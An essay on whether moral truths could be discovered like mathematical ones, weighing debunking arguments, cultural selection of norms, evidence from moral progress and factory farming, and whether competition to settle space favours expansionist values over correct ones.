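If moral truths are like mathematical ones, intelligent aliens should be able to discover them too. Readers of Tabarrok's *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?* (2022) debated this on an online forum. Tabarrok claims human extinction would be a much smaller loss if aliens were likely to fill the universe with valuable lives instead. One reader, David Mathers, objected that humans are more likely than aliens to create what we value, because our idea of value is a human one.

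A reader called Arepo found this strange. Arepo argued that if there are truths about value, or views that people would converge on with enough time and thought, aliens should be as likely to discover them as we are, just as with mathematics. If there are neither, Arepo saw no philosophical justification for caring so much about the distant future, and doubted that our descendants would keep our values for billions of years. Arepo thought that utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, has an underlying logic that aliens could discover.

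Another reader, Linch, thought his sympathy for utilitarianism came from his evolutionary history and upbringing, though he guessed that very intelligent rats or elephants might come to share it. He argued that even a 20 percent chance that utilitarianism is unique to humans is enough reason to favour a human future, other things being equal.

Linch's point is correct, but how much it matters depends on the numbers. Suppose humans have a 50 percent chance of becoming utilitarians, and aliens have the same chance if reason leads to utilitarianism but a 5 percent chance if utilitarianism is peculiar to humans. If the probability that it is peculiar to humans is 20 percent, the aliens' overall chance is 41 percent. Some other difference between the species could easily outweigh that 9-point gap. Arepo made much the same objection, and Linch replied that the exact probabilities would rarely change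 what anyone should do.

Neither of them could say what would show the aliens their mistake. Aliens who thought that 89 times 97 was 8,643 would find the error by counting 89 rows of 97 stones, but aliens who thought that only their own species mattered might never run into anything that seemed wrong to them.

### Whether power requires philosophy

Jim Buhler argues in a forum post, *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, that powerful civilisations probably won't act on moral truth. In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggests that moral ignorance might hold a civilisation back. He thinks there may be a general activity of "doing philosophy" that can uncover philosophical truths of every kind, and that perhaps no civilisation can become truly powerful unless it is good at philosophy and tends to be moved by the results. He points out that philosophy seems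 to have helped the West become dominant, for instance by producing logic and science. Dai stresses that he is very uncertain about this.

If he is right, selection could favour moral knowledge indirectly. A civilisation would need philosophy to develop logic and science, and would also learn moral truths by doing philosophy.

Buhler said he had not seriously considered this and that it changed his mind to some extent. He also objected that Dai assumes there is a moral truth and that people can recognise it, and being powerful doesn't make either more likely. His other objection relies on the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. Under this thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A brilliant mind could, in principle, care only about collecting stamps. Buhler thinks the thesis would have to be almost completely false for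 Dai's argument to work.

That overstates the conflict, because the thesis concerns which minds are possible, while Dai's suggestion concerns which civilisations become powerful. A brilliant mind devoted to collecting stamps may be possible even if no civilisation of such minds ever invents science. Another commenter similarly said that the thesis could be false of minds produced by natural selection but true of some produced by training a computer.

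Dai's suggestion is weaker when it moves from science to morality. Another commenter replied that the West dominated the world because it was more powerful, and that its rise involved genocide and colonial conquest. The methods that made it powerful were mostly methods people could test against the world. In 1944 German engineers launched the first rocket to reach space, a V-2. Concentration camp prisoners built these rockets in underground tunnels, and more people died making them than in the attacks. The engineers had to be right about fuel and steering or the rockets would explode or miss, but their beliefs about what they owed the prisoners did not affect how the rockets flew.

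Dai might answer that Germany lost the war, and that it had driven many of its best physicists abroad by persecuting Jews. Moral mistakes can harm the state that makes them. But a state whose moral beliefs were no better than Germany's would have lost much less if it had persecuted only people with no useful skills.

### Knowing the moral truth and acting on it

Dai's suggestion also requires people to be moved by the moral truths they find, and not everyone would be. The writer Brian Tomasik, whom Buhler quotes, says that if someone published the moral truth in a book, he would read it out of interest but wouldn't feel obliged to obey it.

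People who care about morality often behave much like everyone else. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed professors in the United States and found that 60 percent of ethicists thought it was bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of the professors outside philosophy. These self-reports about a single meal are only rough evidence, but they suggest that years of thinking about ethics can change people's beliefs without changing their habits much.

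Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a reason to expect a larger gap in future. They argue that if moral realism is true, the correct view would probably strike most people as very strange, even alien. People might learn what it is and still not want to follow it. For example, a man buying his partner a birthday present might suspect that after years of reflection he would see no reason to put his partner before a stranger, but he would probably buy the present anyway.

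Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting particular things one believes are good. For example, a woman who wants to help the poor may not want to find out whether something else matters more. They think most people are like her, and that having superintelligent AI advisers wouldn't change this, because people could ask for advice that never questioned their basic beliefs. Politicians already tend to choose advisers who share their outlook.

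Their argument is weaker against realists like Skarsaune, who thinks that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it. If he is right, much of the moral truth is close to what people already want for themselves. The gap between moral truth and what people want would be widest for a principle such as universal benevolence, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer find credible partly because selection wouldn't have produced it. The further a moral truth is from anything selection favoured, the less reason we have to expect people to be inclined to act on it.

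If realism is false, moral truth may depend on what each person would value after reflection. People would then find it easier to care about moral truth, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason to expect different people's reflection to reach the same conclusions. Antirealists usually doubt that there are objectively correct answers of this kind, so it would be odd for them to believe that there is a single correct way to reflect. If people may reflect however they prefer, they can differ about which intuitions to keep, how much simplicity matters and how far to move from their present views.

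Even two utilitarians might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of brain would produce them most efficiently. If they have an 80 percent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have only about an 11 percent chance of agreeing on all ten. This hardly matters for most purposes, because people who agree that malaria is bad can work together to end it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it matters a great deal for the distant future, when people may have the technology to pursue very specific goals and will already have made the improvements that everyone wanted.

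They compare people today to walkers who have all gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, whichever directions they took, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. The comparison depends on the walkers heading in different directions, but humans share a dislike of pain and an attachment to their children, which may keep many of them on similar paths for a long time. Intelligent creatures that evolved from bees would start from a different spot.

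## Whether competition between cultures has favoured better moral views

Most people learn their moral views from parents, teachers and neighbours rather than working them out by reflection, so a view can become common, or disappear, without many people having thought it through. For most of a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet, because a girl with large feet was hard to marry off. In Ding county, south-west of Beijing, around 99 percent of girls had bound feet in 1889. By 1919 families there had stopped binding feet altogether.

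Thirty years is far too short for genetic evolution to explain the change. If culture usually changes in the right direction, as it did here, it might push moral beliefs towards the truth, which genetic selection does not seem to do.

### How a norm spreads and who gains from it

Cultural selection is the spread of some norms or beliefs over others through imitation, teaching, migration, conquest or differences in population growth. Foot-binding ended largely through teaching and imitation. Campaigners persuaded groups of families to pledge not to bind their daughters' feet and to let their sons marry only women with natural feet, so no family had to risk its daughter's marriage prospects by going first. Migrants' children often take up the customs of the country they grow up in. Spanish conquest ended polygamy among Aztec nobles. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about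 400,000, almost entirely by having large families and keeping most of their children in the church.

Norms spread much faster by imitation than genetic tendencies do by inheritance. Suppose that 1 percent of people have a genetic tendency that gives them 5 percent more surviving children than everyone else. It will take about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years, for half the population to have it. If 1 percent of people hold a norm, and imitation raises the ratio of holders to non-holders by 10 percent a year, half the population will hold it within 49 years.

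A norm can even spread while lowering its holders' fitness. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, grew to several thousand members in the nineteenth century by winning converts and taking in orphans, though only a few are left today.

The spread of a norm doesn't show that it is good for the people who follow it. Rules for sharing water may benefit every farmer in a dry valley, but other norms serve the powerful. In 1807 a London publisher printed a Bible for slaves in the British West Indies that left out the Israelites' escape from Egypt but kept the instruction that servants should obey their masters. Foot-binding hurt girls and did little for anyone else, but it lasted because each family expected the others to continue.

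Parfit thought that a cultural explanation of a moral belief might cast less doubt on it than a genetic one. If a belief spread because the communities that held it flourished, he didn't see that as a reason to doubt it. Cofnas replies that natural selection doesn't require genes. If people hold a belief because the groups that held it outlasted others, selection has favoured it for its usefulness, and a debunker can raise the same doubts about it as about a genetically inherited belief. He is right about beliefs that spread in this way. But people also change their minds because somebody gives them a reason, and groups can choose their rules deliberately.

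### How enforcing rules could have tracked moral truth

The best-known theory of cultural evolution, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed, gives deliberate choice a small role. In this theory, people tend to copy the successful, the prestigious and the majority. Once people punish anyone who deviates, almost any norm can persist, including harmful ones. A few groups happen upon norms that help them cooperate, and these groups outlast or absorb the rest. Over many generations, people then evolve to learn such norms more easily. Nobody has to understand why a norm works, so Cofnas thinks this process tracks moral truth no better than genetic selection does.

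He prefers a theory from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Boehm thinks that until about 250,000 years ago our ancestors lived much as chimpanzees do, with a dominant male and his allies taking what they wanted. Then the other males banded together, overthrew the bullies and ruled as a group. They wanted a society in which no man gave orders to another and hunters shared their meat, and they punished men who would not fit in. People who easily accepted the group's rules as their own did better, so a conscience evolved.

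Boehm's main evidence comes from nomadic foragers whom anthropologists studied in the twentieth century. They all refused to let one man command another and had rules for sharing food, especially large game. They sometimes executed people, and in about half of the recorded cases the victim was a man who had intimidated or dominated the group. Butchered bones from the Middle East provide some further evidence. Cut marks from 400,000 years ago run in many directions, as if several people had hacked at the carcass, while those from 200,000 years ago look more like one person divided the meat. This is thin evidence for a political revolution, and recent foragers may differ from ancient ones.

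Cofnas points out that if Boehm is right, our moral sense resembles a sheepdog's instinct for herding. A breeder who has a good sheepdog in mind, and keeps only the puppies that come closest to it, gradually produces the dog she imagined. What such a process tracks depends on what the selecting people have in mind. If they had moral truths in mind, human nature could have come to reflect those truths. Cofnas calls this possibility realist social selection, and it has four steps:

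1. Some people work out moral truths by reasoning.
2. They make rules that reflect these truths and enforce them.
3. People who break the rules leave fewer children, because the group kills them, expels them or avoids them as partners.
4. The readiness to accept such rules is partly heritable, so it becomes more common.

This model could give realists a way for the truth of moral beliefs to help explain why people evolved to hold them, which Street said they lacked. The second step requires reformers with enough allies to defeat a strong man who objects. The third requires punishments severe enough to affect how many children people raise, as execution and expulsion certainly are. The fourth takes a long time and works only if the rules stay roughly the same throughout. Rules against bullying and hoarding meat might have stayed the same for long enough, since 250,000 years is about 10,000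 generations.

Cofnas concludes that the process probably didn't happen, because its first step, moral insight, is unnecessary. Low-ranking primates have fewer offspring, so selection made primates dislike being dominated. A man who joined a revolt against a tyrant could see that he was unlikely to become the next one, or to last long if he did, so it suited him to settle for equality. Sharing meat suited him too, because every hunter has bad weeks. Ordinary desires and some foresight would have produced the same rules as moral insight. A realist who says that insight produced them has to add that what our ancestors wanted for themselves happened to match what was right.

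FitzPatrick complains that debunkers prefer their own speculative story only because they already reject realism. That complaint has less force here, because both sides accept the same history and disagree only about what the rule-makers were thinking. A realist could still borrow Enoch's premise and say that the match between the rules and moral truth is no accident, because being fed and left in peace really is good. But then the premise explains the match without our ancestors needing to recognise any moral truth.

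It would help to look at cases where moral insight and self-interest would lead people to different rules. Foragers protected hunters from one another almost everywhere, but the position of women varied a great deal, and many groups gave outsiders little or no protection. Cofnas says this isn't a serious problem for realists, because they never claimed that early humans got everything right. He may be too generous, because if the rule-makers had been reasoning their way to moral truths, we would expect some of their mistakes to have been against their own interests.

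### Power and the spread of cooperative norms

Boyd and Richerson's models describe individuals deciding whom to copy. Cofnas thinks morality often doesn't work this way, because people with enough power can impose a norm on others regardless of what those others would have chosen. On his account, cooperative norms first spread because majority coalitions forced everyone to obey them, and the norms served the common good because the people enforcing them made up most of the group.

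Biology influences which norms win mainly through what the enforcers want and through some very general moral tendencies that earlier enforcement bred into people. Otherwise, the outcome depends largely on the balance of power between factions. Rulers could in principle impose almost any norms, but norms that frustrate many people's desires are less stable because people resist them.

If Cofnas is right, norms should change when power changes hands, and this seems to have happened when people took up farming. Dozens of men in a foraging band could watch one another and gang up on a bully, which wasn't possible in a kingdom with an army. Farming states had far more people than foraging bands and could support soldiers, so they destroyed or absorbed the foragers around them. The geographer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, partly because early farmers were probably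 less healthy than foragers.

For several thousand years, competition between cultures favoured hierarchy. Equality among men was a poor way to organise an army, so it disappeared from most of the world even though no one had refuted the case for it.

### Huemer's argument from history

The last few centuries look more encouraging. Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that they provide evidence for moral realism. He says that societies have been converging on liberalism, by which he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects individual dignity and opposes needless violence and coercion. His evidence includes the following changes:

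| | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Murder in Europe | About 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 | About 3 |
| Slavery | Widely accepted | Illegal in every country |
| Judicial torture | Normal in medieval Europe | Abolished in Europe and most of the world |
| Democracy | No true democracies in 1800 | About half of all countries |
| Conquest | Earned rulers the title "the Great" | Widely condemned as aggression |

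Huemer argues that debunkers can't explain why so many cultures moved the same way on so many moral questions. The changes were too quick for genetic evolution, and people who opposed segregation in the 1960s did not outbreed those who supported it. Culture explains why a child today learns that slavery is wrong, but not why the cultures themselves changed in the same direction. Slavery may have suited farming better than industry, but that wouldn't explain why women got the vote or why torture fell out of favour.

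Huemer compares moral agreement between societies with agreement in science. The ancient Egyptians thought the earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois thought a muskrat had made the land by piling mud on a turtle. Astronomers in Egypt and America now agree about the earth's origin because they have found out something true. He thinks societies are coming to agree about slavery for the same reason.

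On his account, people begin with badly mistaken moral views, but a few are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of the mistakes, though seldom all of them. John Locke, for example, defended religious toleration in the seventeenth century but excluded atheists, because he thought they couldn't be trusted to keep promises. These less biased people are often writers or leaders, and they argue better than their opponents because they have the better case. Once they have won, a new generation starts from the improved views and notices the next mistake.

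A non-naturalist can accept this explanation because it doesn't require moral facts to cause anything. If people's moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would come to think it unjust and abolish it. But this depends on the assumption that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, which Huemer bases on a general human ability to grasp truths by reason. A debunker doubts that we have this ability where morality is concerned.

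There is also a risk of judging the past by standards that it produced. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that values have, trivially, moved towards modern values, and that people with modern values will naturally call this progress. Someone with a different standard might see decline. For instance, a utilitarian who thinks it good to create happy people might regret that families have become so much smaller. They estimate that if American women had kept having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people.

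### What the World Values Survey shows

Researchers have questioned people around the world since 1981 for the World Values Survey, which allows a more direct test of whether values are converging. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite its general finding that as countries industrialise and then become knowledge economies, people care less about religion and tradition and more about self-expression.

Some of the changes are large. The share of people in Britain who said that homosexuality was justifiable rose from 12 percent in 1981 to 66 percent in 2022, during the survey's seventh wave. Most of that change happened within the respondents' lifetimes.

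Other attitudes have hardly changed. In 2023 the United Nations Development Programme used the survey to measure prejudice against women, such as the belief that men make better political leaders. In the 38 countries with data from both an earlier wave and the seventh (2017 to 2022), the share of people with at least one such prejudice fell only from 86.9 to 84.6 percent.

The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev compared survey answers from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had grown further apart. Countries diverged most on tolerance and self-expression, especially rich Western countries from the rest. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, and neighbouring countries became more alike over time.

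Huemer can say that forty years is a short time, and that the West has reached views that others will reach later, just as some mathematicians discover a theorem before others do. But if people are discovering moral truths by reason, it isn't obvious why income and location should predict who has discovered them. These correlations are easier to explain if values depend on how people live and whom they imitate.

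### Explaining the trend without moral truth

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts that many societies have become more liberal but denies that moral realism is needed to explain the trend. He thinks it is partly a return to the equality that foragers enforced. Most people in a hierarchy dislike being pushed around, and they demand better treatment when they gain enough power. Gaining that power took much longer under kings than in foraging bands because kings had armies.

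This explains why people so often demanded rights for themselves and forgot about everyone else. The American revolutionaries declared that all men were created equal but kept their slaves. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett, later known as Elizabeth Freeman, heard a reading of the new Massachusetts constitution, which said that all men were born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Men in revolutionary France proclaimed the rights of man, but when Olympe de Gouges published a declaration of the rights of woman, they ignored it and later guillotined her. Cofnas asks why the revolutionaries applied human equality only to themselves if they had discovered a truth about it. Huemer could answer that, like Locke, they saw only part of the truth. But it is suspicious that the part they saw so often included their own rights and left out other people's.

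Much of the decline in violence may not reflect any change in values. Cofnas notes that the American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, though nobody thinks Americans disapproved of murder any less in 1990. Policing improved over the same period. Signs of violent injury appear on 13.4 percent of skeletons from Native American hunter-gatherers before Columbus, but on 2.7 percent of those from Inca, Aztec and Maya cities. The cities were probably less violent because their rulers wanted order, not because people who moved there discovered that murder was wrong.

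War can also continue when everyone is sick of it. A Yanomamö warrior from the Amazon told an anthropologist that his people were tired of killing but couldn't trust the others. Each side attacks because it expects the other to. A government strong enough to punish both can end the fighting without changing what either side thinks of war.

Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because powerful people have sometimes given way when they could have refused. Two thirds of the men who voted in a Swiss referendum in 1959 rejected women's suffrage in national elections, but two thirds supported it in 1971. Cofnas explains such changes by empathy. Men cared about the women they knew, so some listened once women pressed their demands. Harriet Beecher Stowe wrote *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852) to awaken sympathy for slaves, and it became one of the best-selling books of the century. People also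 became less tolerant of cruelty as life became safer and richer. Crowds in medieval Europe watched executioners burn people alive, whereas later governments moved hangings indoors and then, in many countries, stopped them.

A realist might say that empathy is how people perceive moral truths. Cofnas replies that empathy evolved because it made animals look after their young and their partners, and he thinks realists must show why it would also guide people to moral truth. This is again the dispute over third-factor explanations. If another person's pain really is bad, empathy helps people notice something that matters. But the history of liberalism gives no extra reason to believe that the pain is bad.

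### Whether the changes were independent

Huemer's argument is strongest if the changes were independent. He lists nine, concerning war, murder, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, segregation, torture, execution and colonialism. If each independently had an even chance of going in a liberal direction, the chance that all nine would do so is 1 in 512. That chance rises to 1 in 2 if a single cause determined the direction of all nine.

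The philosopher Jeroen Hopster argues that moral changes in different movements and countries were not separate. Campaigners for women's rights borrowed arguments and tactics from campaigners against slavery, and independence movements copied one another. Countries also influenced each other through trade, treaties and war, and shared experiences such as the two world wars. People tend to adopt the views of those around them, who for much of the world now include Europeans and Americans. Hopster also thinks people dislike being inconsistent, so someone who has accepted equal rights for one group will find it harder to refuse them to another, whether or not equality is an independent moral truth.

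Hopster thinks it was partly an accident that liberal values were the ones that spread around the world. Cofnas disagrees, because he thinks people in every society have their own reasons to want liberal treatment. Moorhouse and MacAskill take the possibility of an accident seriously. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War.

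They offer two other explanations. Liberal societies may do better in an industrial economy, in which case the trend could end when the economy changes, for example if AI makes human labour worthless. Or countries may conform because it makes trade easier and war less likely. Britain pressed many countries to give up slavery, and the Allies occupied Germany and Japan before both became lasting democracies. Dictators now hold elections they do not intend to lose, which suggests they feel some pressure to look democratic.

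These explanations can all be partly true, and liberal values may still be correct. But if the explanations account for most of the trend, the trend is poor evidence that anyone has discovered a moral truth.

### Sauer on institutions

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Hanno Sauer is more optimistic about history than Moorhouse and MacAskill, although he isn't a realist. He argues that social change is biased towards moral improvement, and that most of the improvement happens in institutions rather than in individual minds. People try new ways of living, protest against old ones or learn that some prejudice has no basis in fact. The results survive in laws and customs, so each generation can add to them without rediscovering them.

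In England, for example, the law came to protect people suspected of witchcraft while many of their neighbours still believed in witches. Parliament abolished the crime of witchcraft in 1735. When a mob in Hertfordshire killed an old woman called Ruth Osborne in 1751, believing she was a witch, the authorities hanged the ringleader.

Sauer denies that such improvements require independent moral facts. Wheels have become better since prehistory at what people use them for, without becoming truer. He thinks norms can similarly become better at helping people live together.

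Sauer also objects to Huemer that reasoning alone doesn't explain why liberalism spread when it did, since people could reason, and some argued against prejudice, long before then. He favours the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation, in which the medieval Church broke up Europe's clans by restricting marriage between relatives. People who could no longer rely on their clans learned to deal fairly with strangers. The theory is controversial, but it offers a cause that was present only in some places and periods.

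Sauer denies that there is any convergence to explain, because he thinks cultures have always agreed on basic values. Cultures do seem to have always valued returning favours and being brave, but they have agreed much less about who counts as an equal, the issue in the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

The usefulness of institutions is also not enough to support his claim that history leans towards improvement, because institutions preserve bad norms as well as good ones. He adopts as a slogan Ralph Waldo Emerson's remark that "things refuse to be mismanaged for long", but Roman law maintained an orderly system of slavery for centuries, which the slaves might have considered a long time.

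### Factory farming as a test

Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that much moral progress happened because the victims could protest, strike and persuade, which chickens can't do. Both have the same worry about digital minds, which people could design never to complain. Because animals can't argue for their own interests, they offer a test of the rival explanations, which predict different things about, for example, hens in cages.

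| Explanation of moral progress | What it predicts for caged hens |
|---|---|
| Victims pursue their own interests | No improvement, since hens can't demand any |
| Empathy grows as life becomes safer | Some improvement, but mostly for animals that people see and find appealing |
| Industrial economies need liberal values | No improvement while cages make eggs cheaper |
| Countries conform to one another | Improvement where influential countries have already changed |
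| People discover moral truths | Growing opposition to cages, even from people who would pay more for eggs |

The treatment of animals mostly counts against the optimists. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of land animals killed in them at over 70 billion by 2025. People found a way to make far more animals suffer during the same period in which Huemer sees liberalism advancing fastest.

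But attitudes have changed in the direction that the discovery hypothesis predicts. Cofnas accepts that concern for animals has grown throughout the world, and says that protest by the victims can't explain this. The European Union banned barren battery cages in 2012. In 2018 about 63 percent of California voters backed a law against selling eggs from caged hens, though it was likely to make their eggs more expensive.

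Empathy could explain much of this too. Campaigners show photographs of caged hens, which upset people who would never hurt a dog. Producers keep the sheds closed, so most customers can buy eggs without thinking about the hens. Laws also protect mammals and birds more than fish, which are hard to sympathise with. If argument were the main cause of these changes, legal protection for fish should be catching up.

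Huemer, who has written a book defending vegetarianism, can say that the campaign against factory farming is at an early stage, as the campaign against slavery was in 1750. He may be right, but if he can explain any failure this way, no amount of factory farming will count against his theory. He would need to say roughly how long reform should take once the arguments are widely known.

### What would count as evidence of discovery

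Mathematicians sometimes make the same discovery without any contact. The Indian mathematician Madhava found an infinite series for pi in about 1400, and Leibniz found it again in the 1670s. Similar cases in ethics would be better evidence for Huemer's view than the spread of liberalism through a world in constant communication, and there are a few. In AD 9 the Chinese emperor Wang Mang banned the buying and selling of slaves. In about 380 Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, condemned slave-owning itself in a sermon, probably without having heard of Wang Mang. But Wang Mang lifted his ban after three years, and hardly any owners freed their slaves because of Gregory's sermon. These cases show that people could see something wrong with slavery long before abolition, which makes it harder to explain abolition as the result of someone first noticing that wrong.

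It would also be significant if powerful people accepted a moral view that cost them a great deal. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the best example. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that it cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years. This is hard to explain by self-interest, although slave revolts made slavery more expensive to defend. Empathy is a better explanation, since abolitionists had shown the public drawings of people packed into slave ships.

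To rule out empathy as well, we would want to see an argument lead people to change their behaviour for the sake of beings they don't feel for. Schwitzgebel, Peter Singer and a colleague tested part of this with American university students. Some discussed an article on the ethics of eating meat, while others discussed charity. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent among the students who had discussed meat, and didn't change among the others. But the students who discussed meat could also watch a short video about factory farms, so sympathy may have helped. Even if the argument alone changed their behaviour, that wouldn't show it was a good argument, because bad arguments can persuade people too.

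Jain monks come closer than most people to passing all of these tests. Long before modern liberalism, Jains in India concluded that it was wrong to kill even insects, and some monks still sweep the ground in front of them as they walk. Insects can't organise, and few people find them easy to love. But Jains also believe that killing an insect burdens the killer's soul in later lives, so the monks have a self-interested reason to avoid it.

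## What values win when civilisations compete to expand

A civilisation that took care not to harm other living things as it spread through space might reach fewer planets than a careless neighbour, whose values would then prevail over most of the territory. Several writers on the distant future expect that competition to settle other stars will favour some values over others in this way, though they disagree about how strongly.

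Civilisations with bad science would also do worse in this competition. In 1999 NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter came in too low over Mars and was lost because one program gave the effect of the thrusters in pound-force seconds and another read the figures as newton seconds, a unit less than a quarter of the size. Mistakes about biology can be just as serious. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a group of greenhouses in Arizona meant to supply all their food and air. Over the next 16 months oxygen fell from about 21 to 14 percent of the air, largely because microbes in the soil used it up faster than the plants could replace it. The managers pumped in more oxygen, but a ship halfway to another star would have no outside supply.

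Settlers who are wrong about morality face no such test. A ship needs the same amount of fuel whether it carries volunteers or slaves, and the air in a habitat stays breathable whether or not the people who clean the filters are free to leave. Two spacefaring civilisations would therefore agree about most of physics even if they disagreed about ethics. The Soviet Union and the United States both landed working probes on the moon in 1966 using the same laws of motion, although their governments disagreed about property, religion and free speech. If humans met aliens who understood electrons as well as humans do, that shared knowledge would be no reason to conclude that the aliens were kind, or that either side was right about how to treat the other.

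Some moral mistakes might still stop a civilisation from spreading through space. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, quotes astronomers who expected this. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves soon after they invent powerful enough weapons, so the ones that live long enough to settle the galaxy will be those that respect others. Michael Papagiannis thought the distances between stars would limit growth, and that only civilisations with non-material goals would survive this limit. He predicted a galaxy full of "highly ethical and spiritual civilizations".

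Sagan and Newman have a point about weapons, but a civilisation can avoid destroying itself without respecting anyone. An empire that disarmed all its rivals would be as safe from nuclear war as a peaceful federation, and neither would have to be kind to animals, or to aliens who couldn't fight back. Papagiannis's argument also has a gap, because a civilisation that can reach the next star has not yet met the limit he describes. Even if growth did have to stop everywhere, a tyranny could survive without growing.

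### Buhler's seven conditions

Buhler's argument in *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference* (2023) has two parts. He first lists what it would take for a civilisation to do what is objectively best:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognise it.
3. The civilisation finds something that it takes to be the moral truth.
4. It accepts this view, however strange the view seems.
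5. The view is correct.
6. The civilisation succeeds in acting on it.
7. It never gives the view up.

Buhler thinks it unlikely that all seven will hold, but he doesn't give probabilities for them. If, for illustration, each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independent of the others, the chance that all seven held would be 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent.

The conditions are almost certainly not independent, though. A civilisation can't have the correct view unless there is one, and a civilisation clever enough to find a plausible candidate is probably also good at checking it. The calculation should therefore use the chance of each condition given that the earlier ones hold. If those chances were 80 percent for each of the first two conditions and 95 percent for each of the others, the total would be about 50 percent. Dependence can also lower the total. Moorhouse and MacAskill argued that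 people may well not want to follow a moral truth that is independent of their attitudes, so meeting the first condition could make the fourth less likely.

The seventh condition is the hardest to meet over long periods. A civilisation with a one in a thousand chance of abandoning its view each millennium would have only a 37 percent chance of keeping it for a million years.

One reader objected that Buhler concludes too much from his list, because moral facts may influence what people do even though people often fail the last four conditions. Buhler agreed, and added that the more complex the moral truth is, the further from it we should expect people's actions to be. His list is therefore better evidence that perfect conduct is unlikely than that morality will make no difference. Even if a civilisation were right only about the badness of torture, that would be important.

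In the second part of his argument, Buhler imagines Denmark and France competing to settle space. Denmark follows the moral truth, which is to maximise something good and minimise something bad. France only wants to occupy as much space as it can. The Danes have to divide their efforts between expanding and making sure expansion does more good than harm, while the French can put everything into expanding and building weapons. The Danes might even decide that they ought not to settle space at all, for example because a war with France would be too terrible.

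The Danes fall behind because they hold back, not because their moral view is true. They would also fall behind if they held back because they wrongly believed that certain stars were sacred. And if the moral truth were that people should settle as many planets as possible, the Danes would keep up with the French, but only because their view required them to expand. The payoff requirement therefore fails here, as it did for the raiders and their neighbours, unless Wei Dai is right that powerful civilisations need to be good at philosophy. Buhler seems right to conclude that how true a moral view is has little to do with how competitive it is. Whether competition would be fierce enough to matter is a different question.

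### The front of the wave

Buhler's idea goes back to Hanson's 1998 paper. Hanson describes a wave of colonists spreading from star to star. A probe lands near a star, builds a colony, and the colony launches more probes. He assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that nobody can enforce property rights over stars that no one has reached. Each star belongs to whoever gets there first. If this continues for long enough, the colonists at the very front will be the ones who travel as fast as anyone can keep up. In Hanson's notation, they behave so as to make

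x/T as large as possible, with G at least 1

where x is the distance a probe travels, T is the time from one landing to the next, and G is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. At the front, G ends up being exactly 1.

Suppose that each colony at the front launches a thousand probes, and ten survive to found new colonies. Some colonists could launch earlier with fewer probes, or fly faster and lose more of them, and still found two colonies. Their descendants would reach the next stars first, leaving the cautious colonists behind the front. Even faster colonists would then overtake them, and so on until each colony takes so much risk that it only just replaces itself. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and moves on. He concludes that colonists at the front will mainly value "whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge". In *The Great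 Filter*, he likewise argues that others come to outnumber colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or decide not to reproduce.

Biologists have seen something similar in cane toads, which sugar growers released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles. The toads' range expanded by about 10 kilometres a year at first, and later by more than 50. In 2006 Benjamin Phillips and his colleagues reported that toads at the front had longer legs than those in areas occupied for decades, and that long-legged toads travelled faster. The fastest toads arrive first and breed with one another, so their young are faster still. Around a tenth of the large adults near the front also had severe arthritis of the spine. Although toads don't have moral views, they show that selection at a moving frontier can be quick, and can favour speed even when it seems to be bad for the animals.

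In 2004 Bostrom raised a similar worry about the future as a whole, that unguided competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organisations while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. For instance, minds running on computers might give up music, friendship and jokes because minds that spent that time working could make more copies of themselves. He thought only a single power able to set rules for everyone could reliably prevent this.

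Buhler's later post, *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), generalises Hanson's claim. Some values lead their holders to expand more than others do, so all else equal, those values should be more common among the civilisations that control the most resources. Buhler calls this trivially true, but is unsure how much it matters. He distinguishes selection within a civilisation, where people with different values compete, from selection between civilisations, and thinks the first would be much stronger unless a civilisation's values become fixed early.

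### How a small difference compounds

Suppose two factions start at equal size and grow continuously, one at 2.0 percent a year and the other at 1.8 percent, perhaps because the second spends a tenth of its surplus on things it values more than growth. After t years, the faster faction's share of the total is 1/(1 + e^(−0.002t)).

| Years | Share of the faster faction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 500 | 73% |
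| 1,000 | 88% |
| 2,000 | 98% |
| 3,000 | 99.8% |

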